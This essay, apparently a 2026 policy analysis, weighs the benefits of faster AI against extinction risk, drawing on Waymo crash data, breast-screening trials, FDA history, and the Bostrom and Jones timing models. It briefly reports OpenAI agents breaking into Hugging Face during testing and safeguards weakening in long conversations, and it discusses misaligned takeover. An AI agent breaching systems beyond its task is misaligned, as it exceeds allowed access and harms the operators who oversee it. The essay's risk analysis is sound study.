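The figure for deaths is the weakest part of the calculation. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths over that distance would be weak evidence. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge, and it doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths.

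Some critics think the comparison overstates the software's safety because human drivers use many older cars. Part of Waymo's advantage could come from automatic emergency braking, which a new car with a human driver also has. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that such dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The age of the cars seems to explain very little of the gap, though. In a study Waymo carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, its taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

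The assumption that every driverless car would be as safe as Waymo's is harder to defend. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their mileage. A government that let those competitors expand because of Waymo's record would be trusting companies whose safety outsiders cannot measure.

Human driving is also getting safer. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) shows about 2,600 fewer deaths than in 2024, far more than the few driverless taxis on the road could have prevented. If the trend continues, driverless cars will have fewer deaths left to prevent.

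### The freeway ban and the end of Cruise

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after more than a decade of testing. In May 2026 it paused the rides because its cars had driven into construction zones, and it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. It later resumed the service, but on 5 November three of its cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

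California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", and the company stopped freeway rides in every other market too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo says nobody was hurt on Route 101. The state acted partly because Waymo's fixes after May had not worked (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

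The ban doesn't undermine the 82%, which covers only city streets, but it shows that a good record on one kind of road is weak evidence of safety on another. Crash counts also leave out a car that drives through a work zone and happens to hit nobody. The ban probably causes few extra deaths, because the city service continues and freeways are relatively safe for human drivers. In 2025, interstates accounted for 26% of the miles Americans drove but only 13% of road deaths.

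Supporters of caution also respond to the RAND calculation by arguing that a badly handled release can itself cause years of delay. Kalra warned in 2017 that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

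California suspended Cruise's permits that month and accused it of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise's statements to regulators harmed the company at least as much as the crash did. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors gave up on robotaxis.

The industry as a whole kept operating after Cruise's suspension. Waymo has driven nearly all of its 271 million miles since then, so the backlash fell mainly on the company responsible. A wider backlash could still make haste a mistake. If releasing a product one year early carries more than a 10% chance of a ten-year setback, the early release loses more time than it gains on average, even without counting the harm to accident victims.

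### Breast screening

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could take over part of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to the usual double reading or to a system in which software scored each image for risk and a second radiologist read only the images with the highest scores.

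AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* summarises earlier results, in which radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers without raising more false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) reports the final comparison. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay (2026).

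News reports described this as a 12% reduction, but the difference was between about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, which could easily be chance. The trial showed that screening with AI was no worse than the usual method, which is what it was designed to test.

For a programme that screens a million women a year, adopting the system a year later means about 880,000 extra readings. Where radiologists are scarce, the time spent on those readings could go to patients waiting for a diagnosis. The delay may also mean about 210 more interval cancers, if the difference between the trial groups is real. Nobody can yet say how many deaths it would cause, because the trial did not run long enough to measure them.

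The trial took almost five years from enrolling the first woman to the final result, partly because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. A hospital that adopted the software in 2022 would have saved several years of work. But if the software had missed more cancers than a second radiologist does, the hospital would have found out only after some of its patients became ill.

### Drug approval

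Medicine regulators have faced the same trade-off for much longer. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was still asking for better safety data in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked before approval.

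Critics have since tried to count the patients who died waiting. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated in the 1970s that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain but kept out of the United States by regulators, could have saved about 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol also damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

A better test comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers with the money and work to deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at no more than 56,000 years.

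Other work suggests that the losses could be larger. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 after a six-month review, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. In *The Lancet*, the FDA's David Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If each case shortened the patient's life by even one year, the loss from Vioxx alone would exceed the limit of 56,000 years. The two estimates are consistent only if most of that harm would also have happened under a slower review. That is possible, because the danger became clear mainly through long-term use.

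The fees mostly shortened the time that applications spent waiting for a reviewer, when nobody was learning anything about the drugs. During Kelsey's delay, by contrast, new evidence arrived. David Sacks's complaint that AI models would queue for approval is a much stronger reason to give the testers enough staff than to skip the tests.

### What a slowdown at the frontier would postpone

Driverless taxis and AI breast screening have little to do with the development of stronger general-purpose models. Waymo uses specialised software, and the MASAI trial began more than a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If every frontier company had stopped training new models in 2023, radiologists could still have adopted the screening system and Waymo could have expanded.

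The mathematical results of autumn 2026 required stronger models. Mathematicians had been using chatbots for years, and wider use of the older ones would not have settled problems that had been open for decades. Few patients or taxpayers would have noticed if the proofs had come a year later. But the proofs are good evidence that a stronger model can do research that a weaker one cannot, and people who want faster AI development hope the same will be true in medicine.

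| Benefit | What holds it back | What a one-year halt to frontier development would postpone |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in cities | Permits, vehicles, evidence of safety | Almost nothing |
| AI-assisted breast screening | Trials, purchasing, staff training | Nothing |
| Proofs of long-open mathematical problems | The ability of the models | About a year of results |
| Treatments for diseases that have defeated researchers | The ability of the models, then laboratory work and clinical trials | Up to a year; less if promising drugs are already waiting for trials |

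As a hypothetical example, suppose AI could bring a country benefits worth $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from models that already exist. A one-year halt to frontier development would cost $20 billion, while a one-year delay in adopting existing models would cost $80 billion. A politician who attributed the full $100 billion to the halt would overstate its cost fivefold.

Slowing frontier development would probably also slow some adoption, because newer models tend to do old tasks more cheaply and with fewer mistakes. A hospital that rejects today's chatbot because it invents facts might accept next year's. But a halt to training could also free some chips for running existing models, which would make those models cheaper to use.

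A health ministry that wants to reduce the harm from delay can fund trials, train staff and buy systems that have passed those trials, whatever Anthropic and OpenAI decide about their next models.

The harm from delaying stronger models is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much benefit they would bring each year. Researchers can count interval cancers but not the patients whom an undiscovered drug would have saved. People who expect stronger models to end most disease will estimate a far larger loss from a year's delay than any in these examples. The estimate will be much lower for those who expect laboratories and clinical trials to remain the bottleneck.

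## How much risk of catastrophe earlier benefits could justify

Some people who expect stronger AI to end most disease also think it could kill everyone. They have to decide how large a chance of extinction is worth accepting to get the cures sooner. The answer depends on facts, such as how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous, and on values, such as how much a very long life is worth and whether people not yet born should count.

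Suppose success would make people's remaining lives *k* times as valuable, and failure would kill them all. The gamble then improves their average prospects if the chance of failure is below 1 − 1/*k*. That limit is 50% if success doubles the value of their lives, and about 9% if it adds a tenth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones reach very different answers largely because they use different values of *k*.

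### Bostrom's risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient who may die on the operating table but will die fairly soon without the operation. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is misleading because it treats doing nothing as safe, even though about 170,000 people die every day. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means that he counts only the interests of people already alive.

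He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. Superintelligence might produce medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, so *k* would be 35. In that case, launching superintelligence immediately, rather than never, would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If the medicine gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

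People can also wait. Safety research then reduces the risk, but some of those who might have benefited die in the meantime. The wait that gives the longest average life is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the current yearly death rate, m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

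### A worked example

With Bostrom's death rates, m₀ is 1/40, or 0.025, and m₁ is 1/1,400, or 0.0007. If the initial risk is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, then r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. The number in brackets is 0.2 × 0.130 / 0.0243, or about 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing that by 0.105 gives a best wait of 0.67 years, or about eight months.

If safety research removes 9% of the risk each year instead of 10%, the number in brackets falls to 0.98, and the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately. Slower safety progress can be a reason to hurry in this model because each year of waiting removes less risk.

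That choice makes very little difference, though. In the 10% case, waiting eight months raises life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,121. The table gives the best wait for other assumptions and corrects one of Bostrom's figures. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* noticed that the entry for a 95% risk and 1% progress should be 31.4 years rather than 14.3, and the formula also gives 31.4.

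| Share of the risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

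With a 50% risk of everyone dying and 1% progress, launching immediately is the best choice in the model. This result depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. When Bostrom reduces the value of future years by 3% annually, the best wait in the same case becomes 29 years. The two calculations use the same facts about AI and differ only in how much people care about living for centuries.

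### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research proceeds at a steady rate. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after they have built an AGI system, when they can study the system itself and use it to help them. In one scenario, safety research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for a year, then 5% a year. With an initial risk of 20%, the best pause before full use is 1.3 years.

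If AGI would normally take another ten years, the best plan in his model, for the same initial risk and similar rates of progress, would be to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's reason for slowing down now rather than in 2023 is similar.

The advice assumes that a finished system is reasonably safe until its developer deploys it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so some of the danger can come earlier. The developer also needs to be able to pause once the system is finished. Bostrom says a leading company could use up its lead on extra precautions, but that leads now last only a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would probably require an agreement or a law.

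Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse a later one that they needed. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms could keep improving while training stopped, so that progress would be more sudden once training resumed. A temporary ban could become permanent. These dangers are plausible, but he does not estimate how likely any of them is.

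### What extra wealth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, starts with economic growth rather than longer lives. He measures how well off people are with a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln(c) when γ = 1

In this function, *c* is a person's yearly consumption, with today's American average set to 1, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, which counts as zero. Jones sets ū so that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption, based on American estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average yearly consumption is about $40,000.

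Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, running the AI for another year gains 10% of a year's consumption and loses an expected 6%. The gain is larger at first, but a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. Once it is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss equals the gain, and people should stop running the AI.

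With γ = 1, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have accepted a 33% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance. If the danger is 2% a year instead, they should not use the AI at all, because even in the first year the risk is equivalent to a 12% loss, which exceeds the 10% gain.

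The difference arises because γ = 2 caps how well off anyone can be. The function becomes 7 − 1/c, so an average American today scores 6, someone 55 times as rich scores 6.98, and someone with infinite wealth scores 7. Even infinite wealth therefore makes *k* only 7/6, which would justify a risk of at most 14%. Ordinary growth would bring people part of the way to that cap without AI, which reduces the maximum justifiable risk to 7%.

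Jones, like many economists, considers γ above 1 more realistic. If γ is 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth, an implication he finds unappealing.

### Why longer lives change the result

The value of longer lives is not limited in the same way, because another healthy year may be worth about as much as the last one, while a tenth television adds little to a person's life. Jones therefore also calculates the largest one-time risk worth accepting if AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

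| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite wealth at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ close to 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Most of the last column comes from the lower death rate. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, so at the old death rate of 1%, a constant stream of well-being is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years of well-being. At the new rate of 0.5%, it is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years. Even without any extra income, the lower death rate would justify a risk of 25%.

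On Jones's more realistic assumptions, the growth that Trump promises can justify only a small risk of extinction. Medical benefits can justify a much larger risk, but only to the extent that the lack of stronger AI, rather than the time clinical trials take, is delaying new treatments.

Jones's limits are far below Bostrom's 97% mainly because he assumes that AI makes people's lives twice as long, rather than 35 times as long. He leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option to pause first. After he corrected an error in his code in August 2025, pausing was the best option in the model under some assumptions.

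### Paying to reduce the risk

If a large risk of extinction justifies giving up growth, it should also justify spending money to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much governments should spend to make it safer. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year.

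Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending on safety could at best halve this risk, and spending a whole year's national income would lower it to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of its income on safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. He says the United States gave up nearly 4% of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the death rate was about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

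Nobody knows how well spending would reduce the risk, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of national income. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. He expects that real governments spend far too little.

His method also applies to a slowdown. A slowdown that cost 1% of one year's American income, or about $850 a person, would be worthwhile if it reduced everyone's risk of death by about 1 in 12,000. That is a small reduction to require if the only cost is money, but it would have to be larger if the slowdown also delayed treatments, because people would die without them. The estimate of $10 million per life also comes from much smaller risks, and it may not apply to the death of everyone.

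### When speed lowers the total risk

Bostrom and Jones both weigh the benefits of AI against its danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (*Existential Risk and Growth*, 2024) argue that faster progress can also reduce the danger. If people already have technology that could destroy them, stopping progress leaves them exposed to that danger every year. Moving faster may raise the risk for a while but shorten the dangerous period. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a month, for example, getting through that period in five years instead of ten lowers the total risk from about 11% to 6%. Richer societies are also willing to give up more for safety, so growth leads people to reduce the risk sooner.

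The argument works only for dangers that grow with the time people are exposed to them, as the risk of terrorists misusing existing models may. Launching a misaligned superintelligence is closer to a single dangerous step, and taking it earlier does not make it safer. If hurrying raised the risk of that step from 10% to 20%, the increase would more than cancel the gain in the example.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit their claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up protective technologies along with dangerous ones. Speeding up AI alone does not meet that condition unless safety research keeps pace, and OpenAI's controls had clearly fallen behind its agents by July 2026. The abstract of a newer version of their paper, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the lowest-risk rate of progress is typically above zero and could easily be high.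 Although this is a good argument against halting all technology, it only weakly supports racing to superintelligence.

Critics had already questioned the assumptions of Aschenbrenner's 2020 version. Carl Shulman's objection, which appears in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, was that the model treats safety policy as one decision by the whole world. In reality, competing companies and countries may each spend too little on safety however rich they become. *Summary: High risk, low reward* reports the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that the model ties the danger to how much people consume, when the worst risks probably come from new technology. If he is right, growing richer would not necessarily reduce the risk.

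### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Bostrom leaves this loss out of his calculation, although his earlier work helped make it a central concern in debates about extinction. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

Even a little concern for future people changes the results of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The commenter who found the error in the paper asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait before launch grows from eight months to about 11 years. People alive today would still expect about 1,008 years of life, and the chance of catastrophe at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

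In replies below the same post, Bostrom says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He treats it as one of several ethical theories that each have some influence in a "moral parliament", and thinks it useful to work out what each implies. He adds that governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about people in the distant future.

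He is probably right about governments, but they do give future people some weight. One critic pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. The 10% calculation shows that giving future people even modest weight can justify a decade's delay.

In Jones's model, giving future people more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. The result above 90% comes from comparing using AI now with never using it. If people can wait until AI is safer, later generations can live longer without such a large risk being taken now.

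### Longer lives without superintelligence

The surgery comparison assumes that the patient has no other treatment. If ordinary medicine or specialised AI could slow ageing, fewer people would die during the wait. If the average person could expect another 80 years without superintelligence instead of 40, the best wait in the worked example would rise from eight months to 6.6 years.

Bostrom considers this possibility. In his scenario with rapid safety progress after AGI and an initial risk of 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 if medicine cuts the ordinary death rate to 1 in 1,400 by the time AGI is ready. With a lower discount on future years as well, it rises to 14.9 years. He doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is, and critics object that this leaves out the main alternative to his gamble.

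He agrees in his replies that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, and that AI short of superintelligence might help achieve it, but he says progress has been slow so far. A government that wants both longer lives and a lower risk of extinction could therefore fund research on ageing while frontier development slows.

### Consent

Unlike a surgical patient, who can refuse an operation, most people would have no say in the launch of a superintelligence. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks a developer should first get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse to live to 1,000. This is his guess, not a survey result, but it exposes a weakness in Bostrom's first calculation, which treats 1,400 years of life as worth 35 times as much as 40. Someone who valued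 the longer life only twice as much would accept a risk of at most 50%, even if avoiding catastrophe guaranteed that longer life.

Another critic asked whether it would be right to kill 97% of people if the remaining 3% could then live for 1,400 years. The simplest version of Bostrom's model treats this the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom replied, under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he meant only that accepting the risk raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He said his later models account for people's dislike of such gambles. He added that deliberately killing people may be different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same.

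Häggström objects that the restriction to people now alive is a "deniability clause", which lets Bostrom publish a case for rushing ahead and then disown it. He also fears that policymakers will take the results literally. Bostrom says plainly in his conclusion that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he also offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" there as a possible practical lesson, and readers are likely to remember the slogan better than the qualification.

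Bostrom told another critic that an analysis of the risks can help whoever ends up deciding about AI, just as it can help a patient who makes the final decision about surgery. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the calculation doesn't give anyone a say in the decision. Delay also harms people who did not agree to it. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so a healthy majority could vote for a delay that some of these people would not survive. But voters who choose to wait can change their minds the following year, which they could not do after a fatal launch.

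Anyone asked to consent would also need to know who would get the treatments. Bostrom's average assumes that everyone would. If only 1% of people got the extra centuries and the rest lived as long as they do now, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 53.6. Under the formula, a 25% risk of extinction would still be acceptable, even though 99% of people would gain no extra years.

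## How fast to go while the dangers are still being learned

Bostrom's formula calculates the best launch date from how risky AI is now and how quickly research is making it safer, but nobody knows either number. Governments have to choose a speed while people are still learning how dangerous AI is, and the speed they choose affects how much people learn.

### The hidden cost of a step nobody can undo

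Economists worked on this problem in the 1970s, when they studied building on wild land, which a government cannot restore if people later decide they would rather have kept it wild. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, pointed out that whoever builds now gives up the chance to learn first, a loss that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

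An invented example shows how valuable waiting can be. Suppose an AI system would bring a country benefits worth $1 billion a year, but there is a 20% chance that it would also do $4 billion of harm a year. Nobody can remove it once it is installed. Installing it now is worthwhile on average, with a net benefit of $0.2 billion a year, or $0.4 billion over two years. If officials instead wait a year and learn for certain whether the system is harmful, they install it only if it is safe. They then have an 80% chance of gaining $1 billion in the second year, which is worth $0.8 billion on average, twice as much as installing it now.

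If officials waited but learned nothing, they would gain only $0.2 billion, so the information is worth $0.6 billion. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed such information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds. If that assumption is wrong, most of the gain from waiting disappears.

Delay can also be hard to undo. The OECD notes that the costs of an investment or policy may be irreversible, and so may the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, a country that breaks up a research group during a pause may not be able to rebuild it.

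### Learning by waiting

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman apply the idea to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, people discover this at an unpredictable date, and some industries can't switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become by then.

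Each year without bad news makes people slightly more confident. They should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, starting with the industries where misuse would do the least harm.

In the numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries using the technology cannot switch back. After 20 years without bad news, the estimated chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

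It can make sense to adopt a better technology more slowly, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when most of the gains lie far in the future, a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. Both reasons apply when the damage would exceed the benefits. For uses where the possible damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

The 40 years is an example rather than a forecast. It assumes that AI starts out no more productive than the technology it replaces, so the first users would gain nothing. Under that assumption, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that no industry should adopt AI for about 18 years in the slower-growth case. But if AI were already more than 25% more productive than the old technology, the least dangerous industries should adopt it immediately.

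In this model, companies left to themselves adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it for the wrong uses first. AI disinformation, for instance, could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the riskier uses more heavily or banning the most dangerous ones until the estimated risk has fallen far enough. A temporary ban is easier to design than a set of taxes because regulators need only a rough idea of which uses are worst.

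### Learning by use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) objects that Acemoglu and Lensman's advice depends on how people learn. In their model, people discover the danger at the same rate no matter how many industries use the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". He considers the opposite case, in which harm shows up only when people use the technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. It concludes that the argument for precaution is "turned on its head" when learning requires use.

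The table applies Gans's two-year model to the invented AI system, with no discount for the second year, and shows the share of the country that should get the system in the first year. In the "time alone" rows, officials learn after a year whether the system is harmful, whatever they do. In the "use alone" rows, their chance of noticing a harmful system equals the share of the country using it.

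| What reveals the harm | Chance that the system is harmful | Best first-year share if officials can withdraw it | Best first-year share if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Use alone | 20% | 100% | 67% |
| Time alone | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Use alone | 26% | 100% | 47% |

At a 26% chance of harm, the system loses $40 million a year on average, so officials who could learn nothing from using it would never install it. If they can learn this way and can withdraw the system, they should install it everywhere for a year as an experiment. The expected loss is small, and they have a 74% chance of finding it safe and gaining $1 billion in the second year.

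With benefit *b*, harm *d* and a weight δ on the second year, such an experiment is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*), which is 40% here. (Gans's 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his own derivation gives a plus.)

If officials cannot withdraw the system, the best choice is a partial rollout. They need some users to learn from, but any harm to those users will continue in the second year. Gans also finds that when officials can withdraw a system, spending money to limit its harm makes learning through use less urgent, because they have less to lose from a mistake.

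Gans's argument, like the broader case for learning through use, works for harms that people can notice and stop, but not for a misaligned system that takes control. Some learning about AI also doesn't depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test. The weakening of ChatGPT's safeguards in very long conversations better supports Gans's argument.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a compromise in which a regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, then uses the results of any trial to approve or withdraw it. A trial is likely to catch common faults but may miss rare ones. If a fault harms one user in a million, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of finding it.

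### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People usually learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a developer that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. Both scaling up and waiting produce evidence about whether the technology is good or bad for society, and the developer sees at least as much of this evidence as a regulator does. The developer is also keener than society to go ahead, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure.

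The regulator doesn't know what the developer has learned or exactly how keen it is to expand. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the scale that the technology may reach by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. It can raise the cap sooner after good news and may stop raising it after bad news. The developer may choose any scale up to the cap and pays no tax. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a simpler kind of speed limit, since its length would not automatically change after an incident or a successful test.

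In their first theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst case for society than the adaptive speed limit. The worst case is the worst society could do under a policy, given everything the developer might know and every degree of keenness the model allows. Roughly, the result holds because the developer is keener than society. If the developer chooses to stay below the cap, its reason for caution is at least as good for society, so the regulator has no need to push it to go faster.

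Several policies may share the best worst-case outcome, but the second theorem shows that the adaptive speed limit is the only one of them that the regulator would never do better to replace. With any of the others, the regulator would do better to switch policies after some events, and a developer that expected this could exploit it.

Neither theorem establishes how fast AI should go. To set the cap, the regulator must first work out the best path from its own beliefs, and if those are badly wrong, the cap will be too. The model has a single developer and perfect enforcement, so it leaves out foreign rivals and companies that cheat. Another policy might also do better on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge open questions about where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. In June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face break-in, they also thought the 2023 call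 for a pause looked premature because stronger AI had not caused significant harm.

### Four rules for slowing a company down

A regulator also needs something it can measure and limit. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, offers four rules for American companies. The percentages and months in the table are the paper's examples.

| Rule | What a company would have to do | Main weakness |
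|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Spend all its compute on serving customers | A stopgap; companies could prepare training data for later use |
| Compute minimums | Spend at least 70% of its compute on customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes | Most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak, when it is least useful |
| Older models only | Use only models that finished training at least nine months ago to do AI research | Auditors have to decide which work counts as AI research |
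| Risk cap | Keep its existential risk below 1% a month, as outside assessors judge it | The assessors' estimates are subjective, and companies will press them for low ones |

The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest rule and move towards the risk cap, using either compute minimums or the rule on older models along the way. Companies would have to publish their safety research because auditors may be unable to tell it apart from research that makes models more capable. If a company passed off capabilities research as safety research, it would have to publish that too, and competitors could use discoveries it had paid for.

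The group prefers the risk cap, provided officials can run it well. Companies could meet the cap by slowing down or by making their AI safer, for instance by choosing a less efficient design that people can monitor more easily. But a cap of 1% a month allows a very high risk by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. The AI Futures Project admits that 1% is high, and says that even this might be extremely difficult to achieve while AI is improving very quickly.

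### Promising both safety and speed

A government that caps the risk from AI may also want to promise that AI won't arrive too late. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines when a government can do both. Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed.

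The *ceiling* limits the hazard, here the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control. Under the *deadline*, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Twelve months is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up if the United States stopped.

In the model, a company divides its compute between serving customers, research that makes its AI models stronger, and safety research. What it learns from safety research lowers the hazard of every later AI model. Some of the hazard comes from running an AI model of a given strength, so it adds up over time. The rest comes from each step to a stronger AI model and doesn't depend on how long the step takes. A slower company therefore faces more hazard from running its AI models and the same hazard from the steps between them, unless it uses the extra time to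 make them safer.

Gan's basic calculation has four steps:

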